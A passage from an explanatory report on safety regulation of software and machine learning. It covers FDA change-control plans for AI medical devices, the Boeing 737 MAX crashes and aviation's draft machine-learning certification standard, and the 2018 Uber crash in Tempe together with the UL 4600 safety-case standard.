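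The next part is a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and deliver the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the previous one. If it compared only with the previous one, a permitted loss of two percentage points per update could add up to ten points after five updates. The maker must not release a version that fails for reasons the maker cannot resolve.

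The last part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, adding support for a new scanner and retraining on more data might each be safe alone, but the retrained model could do worse on images from that scanner.

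The guidance is not binding, but if a maker departs from an approved plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can seek to have it seized.

### A worked example

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 with a change plan. The maker, IMVARIA, then added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If these details are missing, the software uses the first version.

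*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
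| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | Above 30% |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | Above 80% |

The protocol also required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one on either measure. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Specificity rose by 1.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. The lower ends of both intervals are well within the ten-point limit, so version 2 passed. Both intervals include zero, so the test did not establish that version 2 is better.

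Suppose a third version, retrained on more scans, found 42 of the 83 patients but correctly cleared only 169 of the other 217. Sensitivity would rise to 51%, but specificity would fall to 78%, below the required 80%. IMVARIA could not release this version under the plan, even if some doctors would welcome the extra diagnoses.

Other changes would fall outside the plan however well they performed. For instance, researchers have used a version of Fibresolve to predict which patients will die, but selling that function would give the device a new purpose and require a new submission. FDA's guidance gives a similar example, in which software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays learns to detect collapsed lungs equally well. A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol, for example by using a different method to establish the correct diagnoses in the test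 data.

A ten-point loss under the Fibresolve limits would amount to about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 finds. The 300 cases came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so they are weak evidence about today's patients and scanners. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

### How many makers use the plans, and what the plans miss

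FDA's list of AI devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Only a minority have change plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* repeats a consultancy's lower figure of 10.2% for new clearances by 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, so they are not good evidence of a decline.

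Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues studied plans from 2023 to 2025 and called the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The work a plan requires may partly explain the low uptake. A maker has to design tests for changes it may never make, and it usually has to file another submission if it later changes the plan itself. An ordinary application may be simpler for a company that expects one update in three years.

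The plans also cover only improvements that a maker can foresee. FDA responds that it would struggle to judge most new medical uses in advance, but says more thorough testing can support a broader plan. It encourages makers to discuss their plans before they apply. It is also willing to consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go.

Public information is also limited. Only 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had public summaries that reported patients' race or ethnicity. A hospital reading the other summaries cannot tell whether the original tests included patients like its own, let alone whether an update will help them. FDA recommends that makers use representative data, check results for different groups and publish a summary of the plan, but the published summary leaves out trade secrets and other confidential business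 information.

A device can also get worse without any change to its software. A classifier may make more mistakes if a hospital buys new scanners or begins to see younger patients. In its guidance, FDA asks makers how they will monitor performance after an update and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. According to the legal study *From Bench to Bedside*, the agency's 2025 draft on AI devices in general also covers plans to detect such shifts in the data and respond to safety problems.

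## Aviation after the Boeing 737 MAX, and its standard for machine learning

Programming errors caused at least three of the Therac-25 overdoses, but the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX did what its designers had specified. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Three days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft in March 2017, banned it from flying in the United States.

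### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, took part in both foreign investigations. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but a high reading from either was enough to meet the last condition. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with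 switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push but did not fully offset the last few. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

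In November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew apparently did so, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed two brief electric adjustments to the stabiliser, which suggests the motor was connected again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

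### The hazard rating

Under FAA rules, a manufacturer rates each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines what safeguards the equipment, procedures and pilot training must provide. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it should happen rarely and could make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload.

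This rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would adjust the stabiliser immediately and follow the memorised emergency procedure. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and the assumptions were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance.

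Boeing tested the rating by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to work out which of several emergency procedures to follow first, and none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed.

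The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. Its seven recommendations included asking the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had pointed out the lack of good methods.

Boeing could also have reconsidered the rating in March 2016, when it decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. Pilots tried the revised version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor, because the FAA's fail-safe principle does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

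### Boeing engineers acting for the regulator

The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing. US law lets the agency delegate such work to qualified private parties, and most aviation authorities do so in a similar way because it gives them access to more experts. Under the FAA's programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing engineers decided on the agency's behalf whether parts of the MAX met the regulations.

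After the second crash, FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. FAA's members had not worked on the MAX's certification. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) accepts that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator supervises it well, but finds that FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA office that supervised Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the design. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who were acting for FAA.

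Those Boeing engineers had a conflict of interest similar to the one in the Hydrolevel case, because their employer could gain or lose from how they read a rule. But ASME's volunteers answered general questions about the code, while the Boeing engineers ruled on their own company's aircraft.

The panel questioned whether FAA and Boeing had interpreted guidance consistently, including guidance on safety assessments. It also found that one piece of FAA guidance weakened the regulation it was meant to explain. The regulation required the flight manual, which FAA approves, to contain all normal and emergency procedures. The guidance let Boeing put most of them in a separate operating manual, which Boeing could change without FAA's approval. The description of MCAS disappeared from a draft of the operating manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training did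 not know enough about MCAS to judge what pilots needed to learn.

Boeing had also asked FAA to certify the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so some older regulations still applied to it. The panel found that Boeing and FAA had followed the rule for changed products. But the rule let them examine individual changes without analysing all the ways those changes could affect the rest of the aircraft. An aircraft can therefore comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because regulations may not cover every scenario. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, told FAA that they become less likely to do so as systems grow more complex.

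### The reforms of 2020 to 2024

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA must approve each employee these manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with those employees' work. Congress also told the FAA to write rules requiring that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times.

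In August 2024, the FAA published a rule that set common criteria for assessing the safety of an airliner's systems and tightened the limits on latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Those limits alone would not have prevented the MAX crashes, because the faulty sensors set off alarms almost at once.

In December 2023, SAE revised its guidance on developing aircraft and their systems (ARP4754B) and on methods for assessing their safety (ARP4761A). ARP4761A added a method for analysing how one failure spreads through connected systems, as the bad sensor readings did on the MAX. Boeing had chosen to follow the previous edition of the development guidance, ARP4754A, for the MAX, and JATR found places where Boeing's processes could have met the document's objectives more robustly.

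Two and a half years later, on 11 June, SAE International issued its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which explains parts of the new edition that engineers may find hard to put into practice. The notice gives general advice to all users, unlike ASME's yes-or-no answers to individual questions about its boiler code. SAE can revise it as engineers gain experience, without reopening ARP4754B itself. But the notice contains only recommendations, and SAE warns readers not to treat them as regulatory requirements. It cannot settle a disagreement between a manufacturer and the FAA about what the regulations require.

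### Why DO-178C does not fit a neural network

ARP4754B covers aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C covers the software in those systems. The European standards body EUROCAE publishes DO-178C under the name ED-12C. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules. Like IEC 62304 for medical devices, it governs how a company develops software. Its requirements depend on the software's assurance level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

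Under DO-178C, developers trace requirements to the code that carries them out and test the code against those requirements. At the higher levels, they also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. The simplest measure is the share of statements that have run at least once. Stricter measures require each decision to come out both true and false. Full coverage does not prove that ordinary software is correct, but if no test has run the lines that handle a failed sensor, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code.

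A tiny neural network shows why this check loses its value. Suppose a collision warning has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The first, a, measures how near another aircraft is, and the second, b, measures how fast it is approaching. The system should warn the pilot whenever a + b is greater than 1. Training produces this network:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₂ = max(0, a − 0.5)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

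The network gives a warning if the output is greater than zero.

| Test | a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Network's response | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No warning | No warning |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | No warning | Warning |

The first test runs every statement, so it gives 100% coverage on its own. The second reverses the result of every comparison, which also satisfies the stricter measures. The network passes both tests, but the third reveals a dangerous error. When a is 1, the output is b − 1, which is never greater than zero, so the network never warns the pilot about the nearest aircraft.

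*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage. An engineer can trace the error in this example to the −2 in the last formula, but nobody can say which weights in a large network, such as the pedestrian detector, implement which requirement.

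### A standard that no accident prompted

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019 because manufacturers wanted to use learned systems for tasks such as seeing in poor visibility but had no agreed way to certify them. No accident involving machine learning had prompted the decision. The committee's members come from industry, universities and the aviation authorities, and employees of Airbus and Thales chair EUROCAE's side of it.

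The committee first reviewed the existing standards and published the results as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It then drafted a list of objectives for machine learning. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared this list with other standards and guidelines and found that only three covered more than half of it. The objectives became the basis of a new document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles.

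SAE Update (2024) reports that the committee was still working on draft 5B of the standard and resolving conflicting views in December 2023, when about 40 members met in Brazil and more than 100 others joined online. The committee had reached draft 7 by August 2025.

### The draft's method

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V, which runs down from requirements to detailed design and back up through testing. The draft joins two of these Vs into a W. Developers design, train and check the model in the first V, then install it on the aircraft's computer and check it again in the second.

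For a system that uses a camera to find the runway and estimate how far away it is, the developer first carries out the usual hazard assessment and describes the conditions in which the whole system will operate. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) explains that the developer then uses this description to define a separate operating domain for the "machine learning constituent", which consists of the model and the software that prepares its data. If the system's domain specifies landings in daylight, the constituent's might specify the range of distances, sun angles and image blur that the model has to handle.

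The next requirements concern the data. The images must cover the operating domain without important gaps or biases, and their labels must be accurate. The developer divides the images into sets for training, validation and testing, and keeps records that link each version of the model to the data used to develop it. If the runway system performs badly at sunset, an investigator can check whether the training set contained enough images taken at sunset.

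The draft calls its approach to training and checking the model "learning assurance". EASA uses the same term for planned steps that give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must reach the required performance, handle new data from its operating domain and tolerate small disturbances such as noise in an image. In its guidance, EASA also asks for a numerical limit on the expected error on new data.

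In the second V, the developer writes an exact description of the trained model and implements it under DO-178C or the equivalent standard for hardware. The aircraft's computer may give slightly different results from the computers used for training, for example because it stores numbers with fewer digits or adds them in a different order, which can change the rounding.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to limit the effect of these differences. Suppose the runway system may be wrong by no more than 10 metres on any test image, and the trained model's largest error is 7 metres. If the version on the aircraft never differs from the trained model by more than 3 metres on those images, then:

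largest error on the aircraft ≤ 7 + 3 = 10 metres

If the trained model's largest error had been 10 metres, the version on the aircraft would have to reproduce its answers exactly. In industrial examples, Valot and colleagues found that models could still meet their requirements with lower numerical precision or on an embedded computer. But the method only shows that the aircraft's version is about as good as the original on the test data. If the original fails at sunset and the test data has no sunsets, the aircraft's version will pass the test and then fail at sunset too.

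Valot and colleagues, who work for Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, also point out that the draft's objectives are open to interpretation. The committee left them broad so that companies could keep their own methods. Manufacturers have therefore begun to interpret the standard before it is published.

### Limits and objections

The first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will apply up to assurance level C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment finds that a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, describes this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

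This protection depends on an accurate hazard rating. Level C corresponds to "major" failures, which is how Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight. A learned system with the same rating would qualify, even if the rating depended on equally poor assumptions about pilots. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, the study of how people use and respond to a system. The committee is preparing separate reports on both.

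The FAA mainly objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the collision warning, requiring coverage of all valid inputs would make the developer test values of *a* close to 1, where the network fails. An average error could look acceptable despite these failures if only a few test cases involved very close aircraft.

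The committee's presentation, however, describes the draft as performance-based, with requirements set for the system as a whole. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a standard can require both a sound process and good measured results. The dispute is over which should count more when a manufacturer seeks approval.

### Missed dates

SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) took public comments from 1 August to mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026.

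In June 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* expected the first public version of ED-324 in the second quarter of 2025. By mid-2025, EUROCAE had set a target of 31 December 2025, and in August the committee told the FAA that it was aiming for June 2026. It missed that date as well. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for its side of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with a meeting scheduled for 7 December. A report showing how to apply the standard to real examples has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without it.

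EASA is worried about the delay because it wants the standard to support new European rules. To publish earlier, though, the committee would have had to leave comments unresolved, and regulators might then have refused to accept the standard.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, usually in a simulator. A developer could train an autopilot this way by rewarding smooth flight and penalising near misses. The draft's data requirements do not transfer easily to this method because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect; the software's own actions determine which situations arise during training. The developer must also check that the reward reflects what people want and that the simulator resembles real flight.

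The committee has left this subject to a second edition. It is first preparing a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. EASA moved sooner, proposing a third issue of its concept paper on AI in June 2026. The new issue extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which a human may be remote or absent. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the changes.

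### Two regulators, two routes

EASA is writing general rules before it approves many products. On 10 November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, but Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

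EASA emphasizes human factors more than the first edition of ED-324 does. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether that person can realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong. Boeing's simulator tests did not establish whether pilots could do this with MCAS.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. It agrees with each applicant on a method of compliance and records it in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be sufficient. The network is at level D, and pilots can ignore its advice.

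Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as evidence that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. But the case was favourable because the network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers could presumably check the network's answers against it. A system that recognises runways or other aircraft in camera images has no such algorithm to check it against.

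## The 2018 Tempe crash and the UL 4600 standard

Uber relied on the operators behind the wheel of its automated test cars much as Boeing had relied on pilots to counter MCAS within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's own records:

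| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
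| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would usually follow its lane. It wasn't programmed to predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

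Uber had also built a delay into the braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), the software waited one second, without alerting the operator. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms and expected the operator to step in if the danger was real. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision entirely. In Tempe it could not, so the car did not brake hard and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

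At the recorded speeds, the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, 19 of them during the delay. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of about 9.0 m/s² on that road. From 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, the stopping distance would be:

19.3² / (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 metres

Full braking without the delay might therefore have just stopped the car in time, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

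### No broken part

Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the automated driving system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software behaved as Uber had designed it to. Uber's operator training included dummies that crossed the road like jaywalkers, so the company knew about the hazard its software was poorly equipped to handle.

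The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 either missed it or slowed significantly.

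That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

It also criticised Uber for relying so heavily on her attention, because people are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In autumn 2017, the company cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no experience in that role.

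The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay and changed the software to account for jaywalking and to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

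### How UL 4600 came about

Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about automated vehicle development at an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) event on 26 April 2018, five weeks after the crash. Afterwards UL's Deborah Prince began talking to him about a standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The timing suggests that the crash gave the project urgency, although Wagner's talk was about the field in general.

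Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman, who also taught at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical drafting. A panel of 31 experts then reviewed the text and, after receiving hundreds of comments, voted on a draft dated 13 December 2019. The panel's members came from vehicle developers such as Uber, Aurora, Argo AI and Nissan, as well as the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, universities and a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety. UL published the standard on 1 April 2020, less than two years after the first conversation.

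UL 4600 would not have governed the Tempe test. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, and Underwriters Laboratories (2020) excluded road testing from the standard's scope. In 2015, SAE had published guidelines for tests with a human operator, including advice on training and oversight, but Uber did not have to follow them.

### Claims, prompts and assessors

UL 4600 requires the maker to write a safety case but does not set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk. Koopman summed up the approach as "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard's requirements are goal-based, so the maker can use any sensors and software.

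A safety case consists of a claim about a property of the vehicle, an argument for believing the claim, and evidence, such as test results, that supports the argument. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard on behalf of Edge Case Research, phrase these parts as the questions "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?"

Most of the standard's 281 pages consist of clauses followed by "prompts", which are lists of things the safety case should consider. They range from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt has a grade that determines how easily the maker can leave it out:

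| Grade | When the maker may leave the prompt out |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Never |
| Required | Only if it cannot apply to this vehicle |
| Highly recommended | If the maker records a good reason |
| Recommended | At the maker's discretion |

The maker of a car with no learned components can skip the required prompts on machine learning. Other prompts, marked as pitfalls, warn of common mistakes in reasoning. The scope of the third edition, in ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says designers are expected to add their own items. This partly addresses the problem that nobody can list every failure of a learned system in advance. A committee can pool the failures its members know about, and each maker then has to look for more.

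Experts from the maker's development team first check the safety case. An independent assessor then audits it, mainly for completeness and traceability, as Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor can work for the maker, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The assessor reports how far the safety case conforms to the standard, but UL does not issue a certificate, and the maker does not have to publish the report or the safety case.

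### A small safety case

Koopman (2021) illustrates the method with the claim that a system avoids pedestrians. That claim rests on smaller claims that the system detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it cannot. The detection claim needs more detail before anyone can test it. A maker could, for example, claim that its vehicle detects people crossing outside crosswalks early enough to stop, on city streets at up to 45 mph, by day and by night.

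At 45 mph, the car travels 20.1 metres per second. If the computer takes half a second to respond and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs:

20.1 × 0.5 + 20.1² / (2 × 7) = 39 metres

The maker therefore sets a detection distance of 50 metres, which leaves a margin of 11 metres. It argues that the main claim is true if these four smaller claims are true:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
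|---|---|---|
| The sensors register a person 50 metres away | Track tests with dummies by day and night | Every dummy wore light clothing |
| The software misses fewer than one crossing in 1,000 | Recordings of 3,000 crossings with no misses | Only 30 recordings show someone pushing a bicycle |
| The software predicts that the person may enter the car's lane, whatever label it gives them | Simulations and replays of real crossings | The software forgets earlier positions when the label changes |
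| The tests represent the streets where the car will drive | Street surveys and a review of UL 4600's prompts | The maker expands to an area where crowds cross at night |

The evidence for the second claim looks strong. If the software missed one crossing in 1,000, the chance of no misses in 3,000 independent crossings would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But the same calculation for the 30 people with bicycles rules out only miss rates above about one in ten, a weakness that a single average for all pedestrians would not show.

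*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the voting draft of UL 4600 required evidence that perception was good enough, including at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. Both rates are relevant to the Tempe crash because Uber added its braking delay out of concern about false alarms.

In Tempe, the sensors registered Herzberg in time, but the claim about predicting her path was false. Even if the whole tree of claims were sound, the car could still hit a pedestrian if another part of the software suppressed braking. The safety case therefore has to connect this tree to one about braking.

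### Safety performance indicators

A safety case written before launch rests on assumptions that may prove wrong on the road. UL 4600 therefore requires makers to monitor the safety case's claims with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to find out why. A measurement of how smoothly the car takes corners does not count as an indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

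To check the claim about predicting paths, the maker could count how often a person enters the car's lane without the software having predicted it three seconds earlier. Suppose the threshold is one unpredicted crossing in 1,000. If the fleet records 20,000 crossings in a month and 50 of them were unpredicted, the rate is one in 400, and the claim has failed even if nobody was hurt. This rate is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before an accident. UL 4600 does not allow a maker to rely only on lagging indicators, such as collisions.

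Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident might fall within that rate or be the start of a trend. The maker can tell which only by looking at the fleet's total distance and history.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines how this monitoring could fail. An indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim it monitors is false. In the example, a person the car never detects might not appear in the count of crossings. A large safety case also has too many claims to monitor them all, and even a correct warning may come too late for the maker to slow the cars down, keep them off certain streets or take the fleet out of service.

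Their remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves. If an accident happens without a warning from any of the indicators for the lower-level claims, the maker knows that its set of indicators is inadequate. This knowledge should improve the next version, but somebody may already have been hurt.

### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wanted them to try to show that the system was unsafe instead.

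Her concern had a recent precedent. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before but missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An outside company, QinetiQ, was supposed to give independent advice but endorsed the work without checking it properly.

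Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, with people who knew the aircraft writing them in language its operators could understand. UL 4600 includes pitfalls and prompts meant to counter bias, and its performance indicators can expose a false claim that everyone involved believed. Ratiu and colleagues also write a "challenge claim" against each important part of their argument and then look for evidence that the challenge claim is true, which is close to what Leveson wanted.

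These measures help only if the maker takes them seriously. Uber was already training operators to expect jaywalkers, so a prompt about jaywalking would have added no new information. The prompt might have helped by making someone explain how the software would handle jaywalkers, but a company in a hurry can write a plausible paragraph without doing the analysis. The Nimrod case also shows that an outside assessor is not enough if the assessor does not examine the substance of the safety case, and UL 4600 allows the assessor to come from inside the company.

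The maker also decides what counts as safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines a safe vehicle as one whose remaining risk is acceptable under its own safety case. Two makers could therefore conform to the standard while accepting very different levels of risk.

The Tempe crash supports keeping some fixed tests. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, had tested a Volvo with the same generation of emergency braking as the XC90. At speeds up to 37 mph, the car avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. Uber's far more ambitious system performed worse than the Volvo's in some respects, and a simple test with a dummy could have revealed this. A regulator could require such a test alongside a safety case.

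### New editions and new vehicles

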